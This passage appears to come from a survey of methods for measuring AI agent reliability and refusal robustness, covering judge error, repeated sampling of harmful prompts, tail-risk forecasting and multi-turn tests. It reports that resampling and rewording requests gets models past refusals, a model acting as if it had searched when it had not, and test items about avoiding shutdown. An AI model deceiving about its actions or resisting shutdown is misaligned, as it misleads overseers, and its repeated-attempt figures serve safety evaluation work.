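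Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate for pass^20 because, with 20 runs, the standard formula gives zero to any task with even one failure. The Claude Opus 5 figure seems to be an exception, since it equals exactly 241/507, the value the standard formula would give. Under that stricter formula, GPT-6 Astra scores 45.6% and GPT-5.4 scores 25.2%, so the order of the three models stays the same.

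### Consistency as a separate score

pass^k rewards an agent for being both capable and consistent. The outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, tries to isolate the second quality, with the odd result that constant failure earns full marks. MiniMax-M2.5 shows how far this can go. It failed 504 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks on every run, which would give it an outcome consistency above 0.99 with an average success rate of 0.19%. The score is only useful next to a measure of how often the agent is right.

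The score is also slightly too high on average when there are few runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p and we estimate it from K runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, so an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of the 0 given by the definition.

Even so, all 15 models had low outcome consistency, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The tests used a temperature of zero where possible, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

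Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would need no separate consistency score, because it would be consistent automatically, but they point out that today's agents are far from perfect. They also agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be useless.

### Problems with scoring by the worst moment

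Because the risk of a failure adds up over turns, two trajectory failure rates are comparable only if the conversations had the same length. *SaFeR-Steer* allows ten turns for every conversation, which makes the rates comparable but doesn't measure what happens by turn fifty. Publishing the whole survival curve is better because readers can compare two models at any turn. The test also needs legitimate requests, because a model could otherwise earn a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

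An agent's score also depends on the simulated user. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave a customer-support agent the same tasks with simulated users of different personalities. On one task, the pass rate was 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. There were only 19 simulations, so the result suggests that personality can affect scores but isn't a reliable estimate of how much. Testers comparing two models should give them the same mix of simulated users.

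Judge error is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe turns, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one turn of a clean 50-turn conversation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If 5% of conversations contain a failure and the judge catches all of those, the measured trajectory failure rate will be about 43%. The same false alarms raise the per-response failure rate by at most one percentage point.

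Missed failures don't build up in the same way. If its misses are independent, a judge that misses a fifth of unsafe responses will still catch 99% of conversations that contain three of them. Scoring by the worst turn therefore tends to make a model look worse than it is, unless its failures are rare and the judge misses them.

If we know how often the judge is wrong, we can correct for it. Let q be the share of conversations that it flags. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of failing conversations that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of clean conversations that it passes. Then

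estimated true rate = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, q is 0.425, Se is 1 and Sp is 0.605, which gives back the true rate of 5%. But if our estimate of the specificity were two percentage points too high or too low, we would get about 8% or 2% instead. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents keep to the boundaries of an assignment under pressure to reach a goal, uses this correction because its judge flags too much. It treats the corrected figures only as a check on its main results, which include a lower bound based on violations that software can verify.

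A simpler remedy is to have people review whatever the judge flags. If they dismiss nine in ten false alarms, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per turn, and from 39% to 5% per 50-turn conversation. Li and colleagues tried human review on a related problem, checking whether their simulated users had invented important facts. Two judge models flagged 6.3% of 19,390 user messages, and 9.8% of conversations contained at least one flagged message. Two people each reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages. Both agreed with all the unflagged labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. If about half of all flags were wrong, the real rate was nearer 3% of messages.

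Reviewing the flags can't recover failures that the judge misses. Some faults show up only across turns, such as when an agent proposes an order, the customer confirms it, and the agent then acts on an older proposal. Each reply may look fine by itself. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges working turn by turn in a live ordering system missed more faults as the context needed to spot them grew. To catch faults like these, the judge needs the whole conversation and a record of what the agent did. In Thinkingbox, 67% of failed runs ended cleanly after the agent had changed something, with no error in the software's last response. A judge that looked only for those signs would have passed them.

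Judges can also apply the wrong rule. When *CompliBench* (2026) examined judges' mistakes on turns where the agent had complied, 119 came from choosing the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the procedure, while 25 came from enforcing a guideline too strictly. Telling the judge which rules apply at each stage might therefore prevent more of these mistakes than telling it to be lenient.

Finally, any of these scores may reflect luck. An agent with a 97% chance of success on a task has a 54% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, so even a perfect record is weak evidence of perfect reliability. Repeating each task helps, but less than one might expect. If a benchmark has M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for tasks of that kind in general, is

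v/M + w/(MN),

where v is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and w is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is almost three times too small. Their example spread the true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and with 20 such tasks the standard error can't fall below about 6.5 points however many runs one adds.

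Testers can get accurate confidence intervals with a task-clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recalculates the score each time. For pass^20 on Thinkingbox, the 95% intervals are 43% to 52% for Claude Opus 5 and 43% to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so the data don't show which is more reliable. GPT-5.4 is clearly behind both, at 27% to 35%.

Comparing results task by task is a more informative way to tell whether a change to an agent has helped. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks on which the agent began to succeed in every run, and subtract those on which it stopped doing so. They also compare the number of successes on each task, which can reveal smaller improvements. After they rewrote ambiguous instructions for the model Kimi 2.5, the agent succeeded in all three runs on a net nine more tasks, a gain that could have been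 due to chance. But the average number of successes per task rose by a statistically significant 0.14 out of three. The clearer instructions had helped, but mostly on tasks where the agent still failed some of the time.

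## How often does a model that refuses a request comply when asked again?

Researchers measure this by sending a model the same request many times, in a fresh conversation each time. The answer depends heavily on how many replies they collect and what they count as compliance.

### Twenty replies to each prompt

Larsen tested four small open models on the 876 harmful prompts, which came from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The judge labelled each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance, and a prompt "flipped" if its replies did not all get the same label.

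| Model | Prompts that flipped, all 20 replies | Five replies at temperature 0 | Five replies at temperature 1 | Replies that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Qwen 3 refused far more often than the other models, but it also switched between refusing and complying on the most prompts, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee consistency.

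Many of these flips were between a refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as compliance, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8%. If it counts as refusal, the rate is 11.4%, the share of prompts that got full help on some attempts but not others.

How consistently the models replied also depended heavily on the subject of the request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied fully with 46% of the copyright requests. Much of the overall flip rate therefore comes from requests that many people would consider less dangerous, and for which the right answer is less clear.

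In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%), the model complied fully at least once. Larsen calculates that in these cases a user would typically need only two attempts to get a harmful answer. An expected wait of two attempts means a compliance rate of 50%, so in at least half of these cases the model complies about as often as it refuses, or more often. A test of this size would miss most rarer failures, because a model that complies with a prompt 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts.

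The same problem affects Larsen's advice to take at least three samples per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label among three replies matched the majority among all 20 for 95% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for a single reply. Three samples are useful for finding out what a model usually does, but majority labels hide rare failures. A prompt with 19 refusals and one compliance is still labeled a refusal, and if each reply has a 5% chance of failure, three samples would include no failures 86% of the time.

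The average share of prompts that flipped rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, but full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 other prompts. For three of them, the average failure rate changed little between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. For the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from about 8% to 3%.

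A higher temperature can make a model less consistent without making it less safe on average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying with one harmful prompt at temperature 1, and a 90% chance of complying with another. At temperature 0 it might always refuse the first and always comply with the second. The average failure rate is 50% at both temperatures, but the model's answers can change when the prompt is repeated only at temperature 1.

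### Ten thousand replies to each prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries, over three million replies per model, without using jailbreaks. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. For comparison, they also collected one *greedy* reply (generated at temperature 0) to each query.

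| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B are almost the same size, but Llama eventually failed on four times as many queries. Differences in training presumably explain much of the gap.

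Part of the increase from one column to the next comes from temperature, since Angell and colleagues drew the 10,000 replies at temperature 1. But the number of attempts matters too. Within 100 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to only 11% of a subset of 100 queries. For most of the queries that eventually got a harmful reply, the probability of one on any single attempt must have been well below 1%.

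In the same experiment, which model looked safer depended on the number of attempts. Within 100 attempts per query, Qwen 2.5 gave harmful replies to 17% of the subset, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. After about 1,000 attempts per query, Llama had given harmful replies to more of the subset than Qwen, probably because Qwen had more queries with a moderate chance of failure, while Llama had more with a very small chance. The ranking of the two attacks that Feng and colleagues compared also reversed as the number of attempts grew.

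The figures in the last column can be high even if the models rarely behave badly. A query that gets a harmful reply once in 5,000 attempts has an 86% chance of counting as a failure in this test. Few people would type the same request thousands of times, but a short program could send it that often.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Measuring a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by direct sampling takes a large number of replies, because even 10,000 will often contain no failures. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw replies from a second model that fails more often, then weight each reply to correct for the difference between the models.

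Let P(o) be the chance that the model under test gives reply o to a prompt, and Q(o) the chance that the second model gives it. As before, B(o) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. Given k replies from the second model, the estimated failure probability is

(1/k) × [B(o_1) P(o_1)/Q(o_1) + … + B(o_k) P(o_k)/Q(o_k)].

This gives the right answer on average because the second model produces reply o with frequency Q(o), and Q(o) × P(o)/Q(o) = P(o), the frequency with which the original model produces it. The second model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out.

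Suppose only one harmful reply is possible, and its probability is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the second. In 500 draws from the second model, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. If the 500 draws came from the original model instead, the chance of seeing no harmful reply would be 95%.

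Real models can word a harmful reply in countless ways, each with its own weight, and one very large weight can distort the estimate. The savings are therefore smaller than in this example. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They could check the estimates only where direct sampling found failures. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

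Because the method was more efficient, they could test 25 rewordings of nearly every query. They asked another model, Grok 3, to paraphrase the queries, not to find ways around a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for one paraphrase of it.

Angell and colleagues then sampled replies to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk for each query. The share of queries that drew a harmful reply within 100 attempts rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. These paraphrases were the worst of 25 versions, so rewording a request once should have a smaller effect. Still, tests that repeat the exact wording probably understate what a persistent user could get.

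### How much of the compliance is real?

All these results depend on a judge, and some replies that don't refuse are useless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. None of these requests had succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the success rate depended on how they measured it:

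| Method | Requests that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a list of common refusals | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 model judging whether the answer was specific and convincing | 50% |
| Informal reading by one researcher | about 42% |

The first method counts any text without a refusal phrase as compliance, and some of the answers were incoherent passages containing words from the request. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96% when they checked for refusal phrases but 2.7% when they used the Qwen3 judge. They reviewed 50 of the answers, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

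Even the 50% figure could be too high. With 100 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers, independently each time, would produce a 50% success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The manual reading suggests that most of the successes were real, but the researcher had no formal criteria. The figure could also be too low, because a scoring model chose the best answer to each request and may have rejected one that the Qwen3 judge would have labeled harmful.

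Broadwater shows how much the share of incoherent text varies between models. At temperature 0, with 100 replies to each prompt, the judge labelled 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies as gibberish and 1.3% as harmful. Another 0.5% were not harmful but did not clearly refuse. Gibberish made up more than three-quarters of its failures under the broadest definition, which counts all three categories. Google's Gemma 3N E4B produced no gibberish, but 5.4% of its replies were harmful and another 14.1% did not clearly refuse. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the broadest definition, and 4.3 times as often if only harmful replies count.

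Broadwater also argues that repeated sampling exposed failures that a shorter test had missed. In the shorter test, with three replies per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma had a safety score of 0.978 out of 1. Scored by the same rules, the longer test would give Gemma about 0.88. Taking more samples estimates the average more precisely but doesn't change its expected value. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the tests probably differed in something besides the number of replies.

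Judges find it especially hard to classify answers that mix warnings and help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that judges' measurements correlated at 0.990 for refusals of harmless requests, but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One reply that Angell and colleagues counted as harmful warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then offered "general steps" for doing it. Another judge might reasonably have classified that reply as partial help.

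With 10,000 replies per query, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report a failure on most queries even if every reply were harmless. However, the Olmo result limits how much of the other models' failure rates judge error can explain. If all of Olmo's apparent failures were mistakes, spread evenly over the queries, the judge's error rate would be about 1 in 50,000. That rate would produce false failures on about 18% of Llama 3.1 8B's queries, well below the 74% observed. This argument is approximate, because Llama may produce more of the borderline replies that a judge misclassifies.

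In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested each of seven open models on prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. They tried each prompt ten times at temperature 2, which is unusually high. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Incoherent text therefore can't explain all the inconsistency. But about half of the prompts in the original test set were ones a model should answer, so some of these changes corrected a mistaken refusal.

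### Larger models and finished products

These experiments do not show how often the most capable models from leading companies would comply when asked again. Larsen's models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Angell and colleagues tested small models that do not reason at length before answering. Companies train their largest models differently and often add filters that can block a harmful answer after the model has written it. Broadwater did find some failures in GPT-4o, a commercial model, but that model is now old.

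Newer models aren't necessarily more reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved how it handled these requests.

A company that runs a model can make repeated requests less useful to an attacker. Howard and colleagues propose a method that first generates the beginning of a greedy reply. If this text keeps matching the opening of a known refusal, the software finishes the reply and sends it. Otherwise, the software discards the text and samples a reply as usual. At temperature 2, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that the models preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%, and it added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. It would not help with queries whose greedy reply is harmful, and an attacker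 could still reword a request until the greedy reply changed.

Importance sampling could measure the remaining risk in frontier models with fewer samples, but the version that Angell and colleagues use requires access to a model's parameters. For most frontier models, only the company that trained them could run the test or give outside researchers that access.

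## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be predicted?

A test with no failures still allows for a failure rate above zero. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which the chance of passing n independent trials, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 300. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

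Real traffic is much larger than that. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number is probably higher now, because ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and has since reached 1.2 billion active users, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day.

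The 3/n bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) audited about 700,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They more cautiously assumed that the audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out only behaviours more common than 20/n, or about 0.003%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just under that threshold could occur 70,000 times a day.

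After a test with no failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from practically zero to just under the bound. To narrow that range, a forecaster needs more information from each query than a pass or a fail.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues get that information from failure probabilities. A model may refuse two queries in every test, even though one has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 10 billion. If the riskiest queries in a small test have much higher failure probabilities than the rest, a larger set will probably contain some that are riskier still.

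Their method starts by measuring the failure probability p of each query in a test set, and then converts it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can be any number, positive or negative, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Next, they take the ten highest scores and, for each, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this share runs from 0.1% for the highest score to 1% for the tenth. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

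log(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = b − cψ.

Among n queries in deployment, the riskiest should be roughly a one-in-n query. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives

ψ(n) = (b + log n)/c, and therefore p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by a fixed factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query in a test has a failure probability of 1 in a million (10^−6) and the one-in-1,000 query has 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third:

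| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts. Small errors in the measurements cause larger errors in the forecasts the further the line extends. If the one-in-1,000 query had a failure probability of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

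Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a given value is very nearly a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues argue that the scores behave this way by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and they check the fit against data, but they have no proof. Even if Gumbel is the right type, the line may not stay straight over a long range. The largest of many draws from a normal distribution also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of the normal distribution bends steadily downward on the same logarithmic plot.

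Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among n queries, shown in the last column of the table. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. It can be high even when the worst-query risk is tiny, because small chances add up over many queries.

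### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries, usually 100 to 1,000, and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal fit, which assumes that all the queries' scores follow a normal distribution and so gives ordinary queries as much influence as risky ones.

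The average errors were as follows, where a factor of 10 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

(These are geometric averages, converted from errors on a logarithmic scale.) The straight line did better on all three, but its average error was still large, at a factor of 47, mostly because of a minority of very bad forecasts. The method came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. For the average to reach 47, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Those misses were mainly among very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average error in worst-query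 risk fell from about a hundredfold to about twentyfold.

For safety, the direction of an error matters as well as its size, because a developer who underestimates the risk may release a model they should have held back. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. In a later experiment, the straight-line forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so at longer range, as we would expect if the true tail bends downward.

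Most of these results concern the probability that a model writes one particular harmful sentence. Even when that probability is far below one in a million, it is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. But it excludes every other way to give the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies per query and checking each for a key word. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would have a failure probability above 50%. This check still only approximates real harm, because a reply can contain the key word without being useful.

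The method also worked when nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were 14 and 18 points when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in an open-ended task.

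The experiments used only Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which date from 2024 and are several generations old. The longest forecasts were for about a thousand times as many queries as the test set, but a day of ChatGPT traffic is 2.5 million times as many as a test set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale, but checking this would take billions of queries.

### More attempts at the same requests

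Feng and colleagues forecast something different: how many of a fixed set of requests will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps trying each one. They make 100 attempts at every request, find the Beta distribution that best explains the number of successes on each, and use its parameter a to extend the curve. If S(n) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

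S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a.

For example, if 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the remaining 40% should shrink by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, after 1,000 attempts. That leaves 16%, so the forecast is that 84% of requests will have succeeded by then.

The experiments used 159 HarmBench requests and covered twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. The Beta forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual shortcut, which applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N to the success rate observed on each request, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request has no chance of succeeding later if its first hundred attempts all failed. In one combination, the true success rate was 75.2%, the Beta forecast was 74.3% and the shortcut gave 63.4%. The Beta forecast's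 largest error was about 6 points. Its average error rose to 2.9 points when it was fitted to only 40 of the 159 requests.

The formula can also give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to succeed. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are close enough to help a company decide how many attempts to allow before it blocks an account.

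### The shape of the curve

When a is constant, the share of requests that have never succeeded follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same number. Biroli (2026) disputes that the share follows a power law in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts and measured the exponent at different points along the curve. It rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. At an exponent of 2, a tenfold increase in attempts removes 99% of the remaining prompts.

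The disagreement is about the safest prompts, those with failure probabilities very close to zero. A Beta distribution has a relatively large number of them, and they hold out for a very long time. Biroli finds that a log-normal distribution fits better, meaning that the logarithm of the failure probability is normally distributed across prompts. It has fewer extremely safe prompts, so resistance collapses faster once the easier prompts have gone. (The log-normal fit that did badly for Jones and colleagues is a different one, which applies to −log p instead of p.)

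If Biroli is right, forecasts based on a power law will tend to overestimate how many requests remain safe. The results of Feng and colleagues give some support to this: nine of their twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were below the true success rate and two were above it. But the errors were small, and the two curves are hard to tell apart in short-range forecasts. Biroli compared long-range forecasts for two models, and on one of them the log-normal and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. At 10,000 attempts, the log-normal forecast of the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta forecast.

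Biroli's evidence has weaknesses. The long forecasts come from two small open models, and the log-normal version was fitted to 300 replies for each of 100 variants of every prompt, far more data than a hundred attempts would provide. The main judge was also unreliable. In a blind human check of one model's replies, only 14% of those it had flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, and with labels that required both judges to agree. The log-normal forecasts remained more accurate, which suggests the result doesn't depend on the first judge's mistakes.

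The size of the test set also limits what can be learned about the end of the curve. With 400 prompts, the smallest share that can remain is one prompt, or 0.25%. Once only the hardest prompt is left, its chance of surviving N more attempts is (1 − p)^N, so the curve falls exponentially whatever the overall distribution of prompts. Biroli argues that this exponential stretch is a side effect of small test sets, not a change in how models fail, as other researchers had reported, and shows that it starts later when the set contains more prompts.

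None of this settles whether Jones and colleagues' line is straight, because their forecasts depend on the riskiest queries and not the safest.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another approach is to search deliberately for rare failures while tracking how unlikely they are. Importance sampling, for example, draws samples from a model that fails more often. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work on the prompts instead in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its replies.

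They studied replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves. Suppose a tester sends 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest replies. Small random changes to those ten produce new prompts, and the tester keeps only the ones whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of the ten. The longest tenth of this new group set the bar for the next round. If the tester does this three times and finds that 20% of the last group exceed the target length, the estimated probability is

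0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues could estimate the probability of extreme replies with as few as 200 evaluations, and they found such replies in all twelve models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs a measure that increases gradually, such as length, so it may work less well for a harmful request that a model either refuses or answers in full.

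Finding examples remains difficult in general. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for making a model produce realistic transcripts of its own rare behaviour. No existing training method did better than simply sampling until some real examples turn up and then training the model on them, which is slow for the rarest behaviours. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using precise estimates for individual queries as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

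### When real use differs from the test

All these methods rely on the test resembling deployment. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same source, so only the number of queries differs. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters describe one set of requests and one attack method, and may change if either does. Eshra and colleagues build prompts from random combinations of tokens, which few users would type, and describe their results as reference measures, not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

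Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters for more common failures. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those in real use after release. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 92 cases of disallowed sexual content per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 110. For extremist content, it predicted 1.3 per 100,000, and the real rate was 4.6.

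Realistic conversations gave better forecasts than deliberately difficult ones. Across three releases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts did so in seven. However, many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and assuming no change did about as well overall as the simulation.

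The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment and found that changes in what users were asking explained little of the error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. A test that uses real users' messages can therefore still be misleading if the tools around the model behave differently than they do in the product.

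Rates also changed after release. For the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI updated system prompts during deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest forecasting continually during deployment, using the highest failure probability seen so far as a warning sign. The queries would then come from current use, and developers could correct the forecast line as new data arrived.

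Fresh data would help less against people who change their approach in response to the model. Jones and colleagues simulate users who don't adapt, and Biroli's model excludes attacks that improve from one attempt to the next. No curve fitted to the results of Gray Swan's weaker attacker would have predicted how much better the stronger one did. Ordinary users adapt too, but Williams and colleagues' simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have responded or what the model would have done next. In their preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve estimates of average rates.

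## How does safe behaviour change as a conversation goes on?

A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single exchange. The risk at each turn may also rise, and the user may push harder or find a better way to ask. Many tests combine all these effects. *SaFeR-Steer*, for example, attributes its lower safety scores in multi-turn tests to both longer conversations and attacks that grow stronger over the conversation.

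### The same three messages for every model

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, used 500 fixed scripts instead of an adaptive user. In each script, a person with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in other ways. Every model received the same three messages in the same order, whatever it replied. A reply counted as unsafe if it would help the person carry out the plan, for instance by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also told them to see a doctor.

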